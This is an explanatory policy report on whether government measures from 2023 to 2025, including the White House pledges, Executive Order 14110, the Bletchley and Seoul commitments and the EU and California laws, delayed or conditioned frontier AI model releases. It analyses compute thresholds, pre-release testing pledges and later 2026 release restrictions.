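# Did government action from 2023 to 2025 limit when frontier AI models were released?

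## Frontier models, their release, and what governments did from 2023 to 2025

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas most earlier AI programs did a single job. Between 2023 and 2025, several governments tried to influence how companies develop and release them. The White House, and later the British and South Korean governments, obtained safety promises from the companies. President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs. The European Union and California passed laws. Whether these actions delayed a release or made one conditional is a narrower question than whether they made AI safer, and it is easier to check because launches are public and have dates.

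### What counts as a frontier model

Most definitions of frontier AI are relative. In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, took frontier AI to mean highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted almost the same wording (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Under this kind of definition, an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier AI because somebody else has built a better one.

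The White House set a higher threshold in the pledges it collected in July 2023. Where those pledges mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than any then on the market. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as models to exceed, so a new model that only equalled GPT-4 was not covered. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which made it much easier to cross for a company some way behind the leaders.

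Researchers who need to count frontier models prefer a numerical definition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, defines "frontier" models in its *Data on AI Models* as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

Few companies can afford to build at this level. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the number of developers at "a handful". By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI's list of publicly known models above the European Union's size threshold had 33 entries, 19 of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The rest came from Meta, xAI, Inflection and Nvidia in the United States, Mistral in France, ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China, and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

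### From training to release

Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. The company can offer the model through an app or a programming interface (API) that other firms' software calls, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Companies go through several stages before release, and they differ in how they order and overlap them.

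The longest stage is usually pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts months. Epoch AI, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, assumed runs of two to nine months. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In further training, called post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and then rewards it for answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly. The developer also trains it to refuse certain requests during this stage.

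The next step is testing for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Much of this is red-teaming, where testers play the attacker and try to make the model misbehave. Judging by the White House pledges, they check whether the model can help with biological or chemical weapons, help with hacking, or copy itself. The testers may be the developer's own staff, hired outsiders or a government body. Company safety policies typically schedule these tests during training, before release and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A developer that tests unfinished versions while training continues may lose no time, so a promise to test need not delay a launch.

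If the tests reveal problems, the developer adds safeguards, such as more refusal training, filters that screen questions and answers, account monitoring, or tighter security around the weights. It then tests again and writes up the results in a document called a system card.

Companies offer many models first to a limited group in a preview and only later to everyone, a stage they call general availability. Definitions differ on which stage counts as "release". Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A preview for paying customers would therefore count as deployment, but a preview for outside testers would not. General availability does not always follow a preview. Anthropic gave its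 Mythos model only a restricted release in April 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The form of release also determines how much control a company keeps over a model. The company can withdraw or restrict a model it serves through an app or an API, but once it has published the weights, it can't take back the copies people have made.

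Commercial pressure affects all of these stages. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that scaling up further would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably chose not to take it because of strong market pressure. Companies bring launches forward or push them back for many reasons unrelated to governments, and any claim that a government moved a date has to be weighed against those reasons.

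### Training compute and the two thresholds

Laws must specify which models they cover, and capability is hard to write into a statute. Several governments chose training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places.

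FLOP, a total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. President Biden's order of October 2023 used both (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second whose machines shared a site and fast enough connections. A cluster at that threshold would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs take longer because they do not sustain that speed.

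Compute is attractive to regulators because it tracks capability reasonably well and companies can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Models with more training compute tend to score higher on standard tests, which is why Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats compute as a useful proxy for capability.

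Two thresholds recur in what follows.

- **10^25 FLOP, in the European Union.** Above this line the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The line is not the only way in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model of equivalent capability or impact, and can change the threshold as the technology moves.
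- **10^26 FLOP, in the United States.** Biden's order used this figure as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce set something more refined, with a far lower line of 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. California later wrote 10^26 into its own definition of a frontier model.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, illustrates the gap between the European and American thresholds. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The estimate is based on the hardware and the length of the training run, and Epoch AI rates it as low-precision. However, the true figure would have to be less than half the estimate to put GPT-4 below the European threshold, and nearly five times the estimate to put it above the American one.

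So the tenfold gap decides which models a rule touches. All 33 models on Epoch AI's list stand at or above 10^25, by estimate or by inference. For 25 of them Epoch AI gives a number, and only two of those numbers exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a frankly speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok-3 was the first, and xAI released it in February 2025. By then Biden's order was gone. President Trump had rescinded it on 20 January, a date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On these estimates, no company released a model above the order's general threshold while the order stood. (It also covered training that was planned or under way, so a company could owe a report long before it had anything to release.)

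Another weakness of the thresholds is that lawmakers and outside estimators count training compute differently. The preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning before deployment. California counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Epoch AI counts the final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. An outside estimate close to a threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether a model crosses it. Where Epoch AI has to infer compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

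Training compute does not always track capability. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI lists at 6.4 × 10^25. If both are right, OpenAI's flagship of 2025 was below the American threshold of 10^26. Over time, the threshold could also cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI's central projection, from May 2025, was that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, most of which could hardly be at the frontier by then. California's legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027.

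### The measures, in order

This report covers seven government actions. One is a veto by California's governor, included because the vetoed bill was among the most contested attempts of the period to regulate frontier models.

| Date | Measure | Whom it addressed | Was it law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven US companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | No |
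| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Companies developing, or planning to develop, models above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration and statement on safety testing | 28 countries and the EU; leading developers joined the statement on testing | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | No |
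| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million | No, the bill died |
| August 2025 | EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Companies supplying such models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic-risk models | Yes |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes |

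Promises came well before statutes. Of the four measures from 2023 and the first half of 2024, only the executive order had legal force, which came from an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. The order lasted less than fifteen months. The White House had described the July 2023 pledges as only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Wang and colleagues point out that the pledges did not end with the order.

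Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed commitments at the White House in July 2023. All seven, with Amazon represented by its cloud division, are also listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement on testing that came out of Bletchley, and all seven signed again in Seoul. By mid-2024 each had made overlapping promises to several governments, which makes it hard to attribute anything they did to one promise in particular. China's participation was less consistent. Its government joined the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the governments listed in the testing statement, and one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul.

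Both statutes are so recent that much of the evidence about them dates from 2026. The EU duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them against the most advanced models until 2 August 2026, according to its guidance. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and California's Attorney General enforces its civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

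### Two claims that rest on the same facts

People cite these measures to support two opposite accounts. In one, governments acted early. The White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the administration had "acted decisively". Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called the first set of pledges real and concrete. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the Seoul commitments "a world first" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

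The other view is that regulation slows AI down. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported for *Fortune* that the tech industry called SB 1047 an innovation killer. Governor Gavin Newsom shared some of that worry. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He objected at least as much to regulating models by size, however, and he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Under President Trump, the worry that regulation would slow AI became federal policy, and CSIS describes the administration as actively opposing state laws on frontier models.

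Both stories assume that the measures changed what companies did. For releases, both imply that at least one model came out later, or on different terms, than its developer would otherwise have chosen. If there is no such model, then as far as launches are concerned, all that remains of the first story is that governments were early to talk and to collect signatures. The second would depend on a slowdown elsewhere, perhaps in compliance costs or in projects that smaller firms never started. Neither story would be refuted outright; published test results, for example, may be worth having even if every launch goes ahead on schedule.

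It is hard to know what a company would have done without government action. Wang and colleagues used public documents to score sixteen companies on their White House pledges and recommended, among other things, that companies say whether they had changed anything because of the pledges. Two years after the first companies signed, the public record mostly did not show whether they had.

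## What makes a limit on release timing binding

### Two senses of "binding"

A duty is legally binding when an authority can enforce it with a sanction, such as a fine or an order to stop. A duty or promise is binding in practice when it changes the date or terms of a release from what the developer would otherwise have chosen. Because people use "binding" for both, proof of one is easily mistaken for proof of the other.

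*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international law, defines legal force by three properties: whether a rule legally obliges anyone, how precisely it describes the conduct it requires, and whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it. The definition leaves out obedience so that researchers can still ask whether legal force produces it.

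Compliance is also a poor measure of a limit's effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, according to *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000). Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though the Soviet Union falsified its figures, and the quotas had very little effect. An AI company that keeps a promise to test its models before release may likewise be doing what it would have done without the promise.

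The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models show that a legal duty can exist without visibly affecting launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found no strong evidence that the Act delayed or prevented any of them. The example is imperfect because the data end before August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. But some providers did not meet the duties even then. The Act requires a public summary of each model's training data, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that 20 of these summaries had not been published.

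GPT-5.6 is the opposite case, because no law required the restrictions on its release. OpenAI announced this family of models on 26 June 2026 but gave access only to a small group of partners, which *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the US government had requested. The group was about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). President Trump had signed an order on 2 June that set up government reviews of up to 30 days before release, but the order described participation as voluntary, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) for the Associated Press. It also gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).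 Even so, the public got GPT-5.6 only on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, once the administration had approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

### Four forms a measure can take

Of the four kinds of government measure, release gates give an outsider the most control over a launch, followed by release conditions, notice duties and voluntary commitments.

Under a release gate, a company may not release a model until someone outside the company approves. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and discuss gates at three points: before training, before publication of the weights and before access through an API. They draw on how American regulators handle other dangerous things. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs before they reach the market, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission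 licenses both the construction and the operation of reactors. The idea once had support inside the AI industry. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. A gate is the only form of limit that blocks a release when the authority does nothing.

A release condition is something the developer must do or establish before release, without needing anyone's approval. The developer decides whether it has met the condition, and an authority that disagrees usually has to act after the release. Conditions range from substantial work, such as tests and added safeguards, to a written explanation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks require companies to explain why they are going ahead with a release.

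A notice duty requires a company to tell an authority or the public something, but does not itself hold up the release. Whether a requirement is a notice duty or a release condition depends more on its deadline than its content. A safety report due a month after launch is a notice duty, but requiring the same report before launch makes it a release condition, though perhaps one that is very easy to meet. Governments may also move from one form to another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval to start. That proposal concerns training, but a government could take the same steps with release.

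Comparisons between countries can easily blur these kinds of requirement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance capacity in tiers, combines approval, licensing and filing requirements into a single indicator. A government that must approve every model and one that only collects filings would both meet it. The paper separately assesses records of actual intervention, which are more relevant to this report.

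A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government, and breaking it carries no legal sanction in itself. It has the least legal force, but its content can be stricter than a statute's. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration can have exactly the same substance as a treaty or a law. A promise never to release a model above some level of risk, if kept, restricts a company more than a legal duty to file a form. However, the company usually sets that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists company safety frameworks, one of which has a risk level labelled "do not release", but the company that wrote the label also measures the risk.

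A broken promise can still have indirect legal consequences. According to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission has signalled that deceptive claims about AI can trigger enforcement even without an AI-specific law, and regulators and courts often use voluntary standards as reference points. A company that advertised safety tests it had never run might therefore face enforcement, but for the false statement and only after the model's release.

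### Five possible effects

A measure counts as delaying a model only if the model comes out later, either everywhere or in one region, as when Americans can use it weeks before Europeans. A measure may instead place conditions on the release, so that the model comes out on time but only for some users, or with safeguards the developer would not otherwise have added. It may also have no effect on the launch.

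GPT-5.6 therefore counts as restricted, since paying customers, a group of about 20 companies, had access to it on 26 June. For everyone else, the effect was the same as a 13-day delay.

A restricted release does not by itself show whether the developer or the government caused the restriction. Anthropic chose to limit Mythos to selected companies because of the risk that hackers would exploit it. When Anthropic later proposed adding about 70 companies, the White House opposed the expansion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The restriction looked much the same from outside before and after the White House objected.

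### How to calculate a delay

A duty delays a launch only if the company is still working on it, or waiting for someone else, when the model is otherwise ready:

**delay = max(0, date the duty is met − date the model is otherwise ready)**

The formula uses "max" because finishing a duty early does not bring a launch forward. Suppose a model will be ready on day 60. A report finished on day 10 gives 10 − 60 = −50, so the delay is zero. A review that ends on day 75 delays the launch by 75 − 60 = 15 days. If the company has both duties and works on them at the same time, the delay is still 15 days, because only the later finish date matters. If an authority never approves the launch, the delay is indefinite.

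The delay a review causes thus depends on when it starts as well as how long it lasts. Trump's June order set a 30-day maximum. If a company will otherwise be ready to release its model on day 60, it can hand the model over on day 30 without any delay, but if it waits until day 60, the release is delayed by up to 30 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. To be sure of avoiding a delay under that draft, the company would have had to hand over the model three months before it was ready, when there might not have been much to review. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a participating company would launch later than one that stayed out. By the formula, this is true only to the extent that the review continues after the company has finished its own preparations.

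A model is "otherwise ready" only after any delay the company chooses out of caution. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Because Anthropic chose this delay, the six weeks make the model's ready date later and don't count as delay caused by governments.

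The formula is hard to apply because only the company knows when the model would otherwise have been ready, and sometimes even the company isn't sure. For GPT-5.6, the obvious estimate of the delay is 13 days, but this assumes that OpenAI would have opened the model to everyone on 26 June. Axios reported that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release, though not under such severe restrictions. If it would have staggered the release anyway, the government delayed public access by less than 13 days. However, OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month, and if those talks had already pushed back the preview, the true figure is higher.

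### Five questions for each measure

The same questions can be put to every measure from 2023 to 2025:

1. Did the measure cover the model?
2. Was it in force at launch?
3. Did it require something before release?
4. Could anyone outside the company stop the release or punish a breach?
5. Is there evidence that the date or terms changed?

Questions 1 to 4 can mostly be answered by reading texts and checking dates. If the answer to any of them is no, the measure did not legally limit that launch. Question 5 is about practice, and the answer can be yes even when the law required nothing. For example, the answers to questions 3 and 4 are no for Trump's June order, but the terms of the GPT-5.6 release clearly changed at the government's request.

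A statement the company made at the time, naming the government's part in the decision, is among the strongest evidence for question 5, and one exists for GPT-5.6. Dated internal documents are at least as strong. A gap between launch dates in two regions is weaker evidence, since translation or a shortage of computing power could also explain it. A launch that simply came late after a new law is weaker still. A "no" to question 5 means only that nobody has found such evidence, and the launch record is too sparse to show small delays.

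### The argument that no binding limit existed

The case against the measures of 2023 to 2025 goes like this:

1. A measure limited release timing in practice only if at least one model came out later, or on different terms, than its developer would otherwise have chosen.
2. A measure could do this by making a launch wait for approval, by requiring work that finished after the model was ready, or by threatening a penalty for going ahead.
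3. None of the measures required anyone's approval.
4. Companies could finish the tests and documents the measures did require before their models were ready.
5. No company had reason to fear a penalty for launching. The pledges carried none, the executive order penalised at most a failure to report, and the European and Californian penalties did not start until 2026.
6. No public record shows a launch that changed because of one of these measures.

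So none of the measures limited release timing in practice.

Some of the duties were legally binding or have since become so, which is consistent with the argument. Rost (2026) makes the legal part of the argument most bluntly in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, stating that no institution can compel a frontier laboratory to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. Rost notes that California's SB 53 covers reporting and gives no authority over deployment, and that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot block a release it considers unsafe.

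Rost wrote that in April 2026, and the general claim was out of date within two months. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The order is a clear case of a binding limit, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented. Premise 3 still holds, because the order rested on export controls, not on any of the measures in question. But the order does show that a government may hold a power for years before using it on AI. A study by Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, summarised in University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, describes such American powers as "regulatory leashes" that are more binding than the EU's rules.

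Premise 4 seems the weakest of the premises about the measures themselves, because it depends on each company's calendar, which outsiders rarely see. Premise 5 is sound for 2023 to 2025, but companies faced penalties from 2026, so it cannot rule out effects that appeared then.

### Objections, and the evidence each would need

One objection is that companies comply in advance. A company that knows it will owe a test or a report starts early and plans around it. The work is done by the time the company calls the model ready, so the formula gives zero, even though the duty may have lengthened the whole schedule. If this happened, the gap between the end of training and launch should have grown once a duty applied, and grown more for covered models than for others. Planning documents from before and after would be better evidence. Evidence that a company used a safeguard only where a law required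 it would also help. Showing only that companies did what the measure required would not be enough, for the reason the whaling quotas illustrate.

Delays may also stay hidden, because outsiders cannot see a company miss a date it never announced. GovAI compared European and British launches with American ones, so its comparison would miss a measure that delayed a model equally everywhere. Evidence of a hidden delay would have to come from inside, through memos, court filings or former employees. For example, The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6. Companies that resent a restriction also have a motive to say so publicly. OpenAI used its own launch announcement to argue that this kind of process should not become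 the default. A long run of hidden, unwelcome delays is therefore somewhat hard to believe, though a company that wanted to look cooperative might well keep quiet.

The best-supported objection to premise 2 is that it leaves out informal pressure, which works without law. GPT-5.6 shows that this can happen, but not that pressure alone is enough, because OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department act against its main rival, Anthropic. *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState that relays an official's account to Axios, reports that the administration first pressed Anthropic to pause the release and issued the order only after Anthropic declined.

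For 2023 to 2025, this objection would need evidence of a dated request from an official, followed by a change in a company's plans. There is some reason to doubt that this happened, at least in the United States. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the GPT-5.6 request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. However, Axios could only count known requests, and its statement does not cover requests from the UK government or the EU.

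## Pledges to test before release: the White House and Bletchley

### What the companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises at the White House. They would red-team their models with their own staff and outsiders, share information about risks with one another and governments, guard unreleased model weights against theft, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also help the public recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study harms to society such as bias, and build AI for purposes like early cancer detection. Only the promises on red-teaming and public reports relate closely to model releases, and the reports had no deadline.

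The White House published the testing promise in two versions. In the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The testing clause in the longer document with the full commitments leaves out "before their release". In that clause, the companies promise a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope.

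The omission probably wasn't meant to change anything. In its introduction to the longer document, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. The companies also promised to publish the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which suggests testing before deployment. Still, a company could read the wording as allowing it to release a model before it finished red-teaming.

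Even on the stricter reading, the promise has no minimum length of testing. The companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the model's use of tools and physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks. They did not agree on how much testing any of these needs, so either a week or six months could count.

The pledge to test also set no standard that a model had to meet before release. If testers found that a model gave real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company could publish as much of this as was responsible, launch the model anyway, and still have kept its promise. The White House also created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to tell the public about it, which Wang and colleagues, who later scored the companies on the pledges, call a key design flaw.

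These omissions matter for the delay formula because the company decides when it has met the duty and can always set that date to the day the model is otherwise ready. If the companies had instead promised sixty days of outside testing on the finished model, a model finished on 1 March could not have come out before 30 April, and outsiders who knew the finish date could have checked whether the company kept its promise. Under the actual pledges, a company that postponed its launch to fix a problem it had found would have been acting on its own judgement of the risk.

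The promise may have had some force anyway. Once a company had told the president it would test its models, its safety staff could cite that promise when a product manager wanted to skip a step, and journalists could ask whether the company had kept it. But evidence of this effect would have to show a launch date that changed, and a company could equally well have satisfied both groups by starting its tests earlier.

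### Which models the promise covered

The July promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", but it is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each later launch. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note, took the clause to cover the next generation of models. If the threshold stayed at the July 2023 level, nearly every later flagship model would have crossed it. If it rose with each more powerful model, a company would have to test a new model only if it was the most powerful in the world at release.

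The September 2023 wording removed this problem by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one, so a company could tell from its own products whether a model was covered. However, the company still judged what counted as "overall more powerful", and the promise did not cover a cheaper or faster model that was slightly less powerful than its flagship.

The same revision also loosened the testing requirements. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which eight more companies accepted that September, the list of risks applies only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming also has to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Some of this is reasonable, since a company that makes image software has little reason to test whether the software can copy itself across the internet. But the company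 again decides what is relevant. The document doesn't specify whether the new terms replaced the old ones for the first seven signatories, which included most of the leading American developers.

### What the companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies kept their promises by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments. They scored all sixteen signatories on every indicator, for a total of 480 decisions. A company earned a point if documents it had made public by 31 December 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

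Two of the researchers scored each case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attribute much of the initial disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. An official would struggle to tell a company that it had broken a commitment when two people who had studied the text closely disagreed about compliance in a quarter of cases.

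The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to show progress.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but this doesn't match its reported scores. Three companies earned two of the three points, eleven earned none, and the other two earned at most one each, for a total of at most 8 points out of 48.) A zero may also mean that a company keeps its security arrangements secret, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically.

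The indicator most relevant to release timing is whether a company had red-teamed for all the kinds of risk named in the pledge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point. So almost a year and a half after the first signing, the other fourteen companies had not published enough to show that they had done the testing described in the first commitment. Some may have done it privately, since they had promised to publish only reports on new models.

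The study scores disclosure, not launch dates, so it can't show whether the pledges affected a launch. A company that tested for six months and published nothing could score lower than one that tested for an afternoon and described the work well. OpenAI's 83% and Apple's 13% therefore don't show whether either company delayed or rushed a release.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to publish documents, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the pledges better. If so, the pledges partly described what the leading companies already did. But this is a guess from a correlation. The September group may instead have scored lower because several of its members hardly develop models at all, and some commitments suit them badly.

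According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories about their pledges for *MIT Technology Review* a year after they signed, and six answered. The replies showed some work on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on sharing information or reporting publicly. This is consistent with companies keeping the promise to test, but the replies don't show whether any of them tested for longer because of it.

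### Two documents from Bletchley

Under the White House pledges, companies tested their own models or chose the outsiders who did. The British government wanted to do some of the testing itself, and had asked to do so before the pledges were made. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023 and got them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. In June, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes.

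Officials then had to work out what they had been promised. They asked for the model weights, which would have allowed deeper examination than a chat interface. The companies refused to consider it, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have asked for them too. The officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They were in a weak position to delay any launch because, TIME reports, they thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and lose access altogether.

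The Bletchley summit of November 2023 produced two easily confused documents. One of them, the Bletchley Declaration, was an agreement among countries, and no companies signed it. Its signatories, including the UK government, affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration does not require developers to do anything before releasing a model.

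The second document, a chair's statement on safety testing, did involve companies. Ten countries and the EU took part in the session, along with Mistral, xAI and the seven companies that had made the July pledges at the White House. According to the UK government, the participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Under the statement, governments have a role in seeing that outside tests happen, and these tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The statement contains no promise by a company to hand over a model for testing or to wait for the results before releasing it.

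British officials described the outcome more strongly elsewhere. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. In its summary of the whole summit, the government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. A week later, the government told Parliament that the companies had made commitments "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models" (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

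The companies may have promised more in private than the statement records. The government's public descriptions of the pledges were stronger than the companies' own quotations in the press release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see the institute launch, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he looked forward to "partnering closely". Neither mentioned giving access to a particular model by a particular date. The day after the summit, Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that it was not clear which models would be tested, or when.

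Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reported that the agreement was voluntary, and that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be needed later but wanted to move quickly without them.

### The British institute and the dispute over access

Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the task force Sunak had set up that spring, took on the job of testing. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) said that it was "not a regulator" and was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". The institute did not aim to declare any system safe. It could not test every model, so it chose models by risk, which it estimated from training compute and how widely available the models would be.

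The company could launch a model even if the institute had no time to test it, whereas a release gate would have delayed the launch.

The nearest thing to evidence that government tests might delay a launch came the same month. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that companies were urging Britain to speed up its tests. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Companies would have less reason to ask if they intended to ignore the tests. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and Gale names no model whose launch was waiting. Companies might also want quick results because the results are less useful to them after launch.

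The government's answer came close to a release condition. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* quotes it as saying that where the institute found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". But this expectation did not give the government power to stop a launch, and the companies were free to decide which action was relevant.

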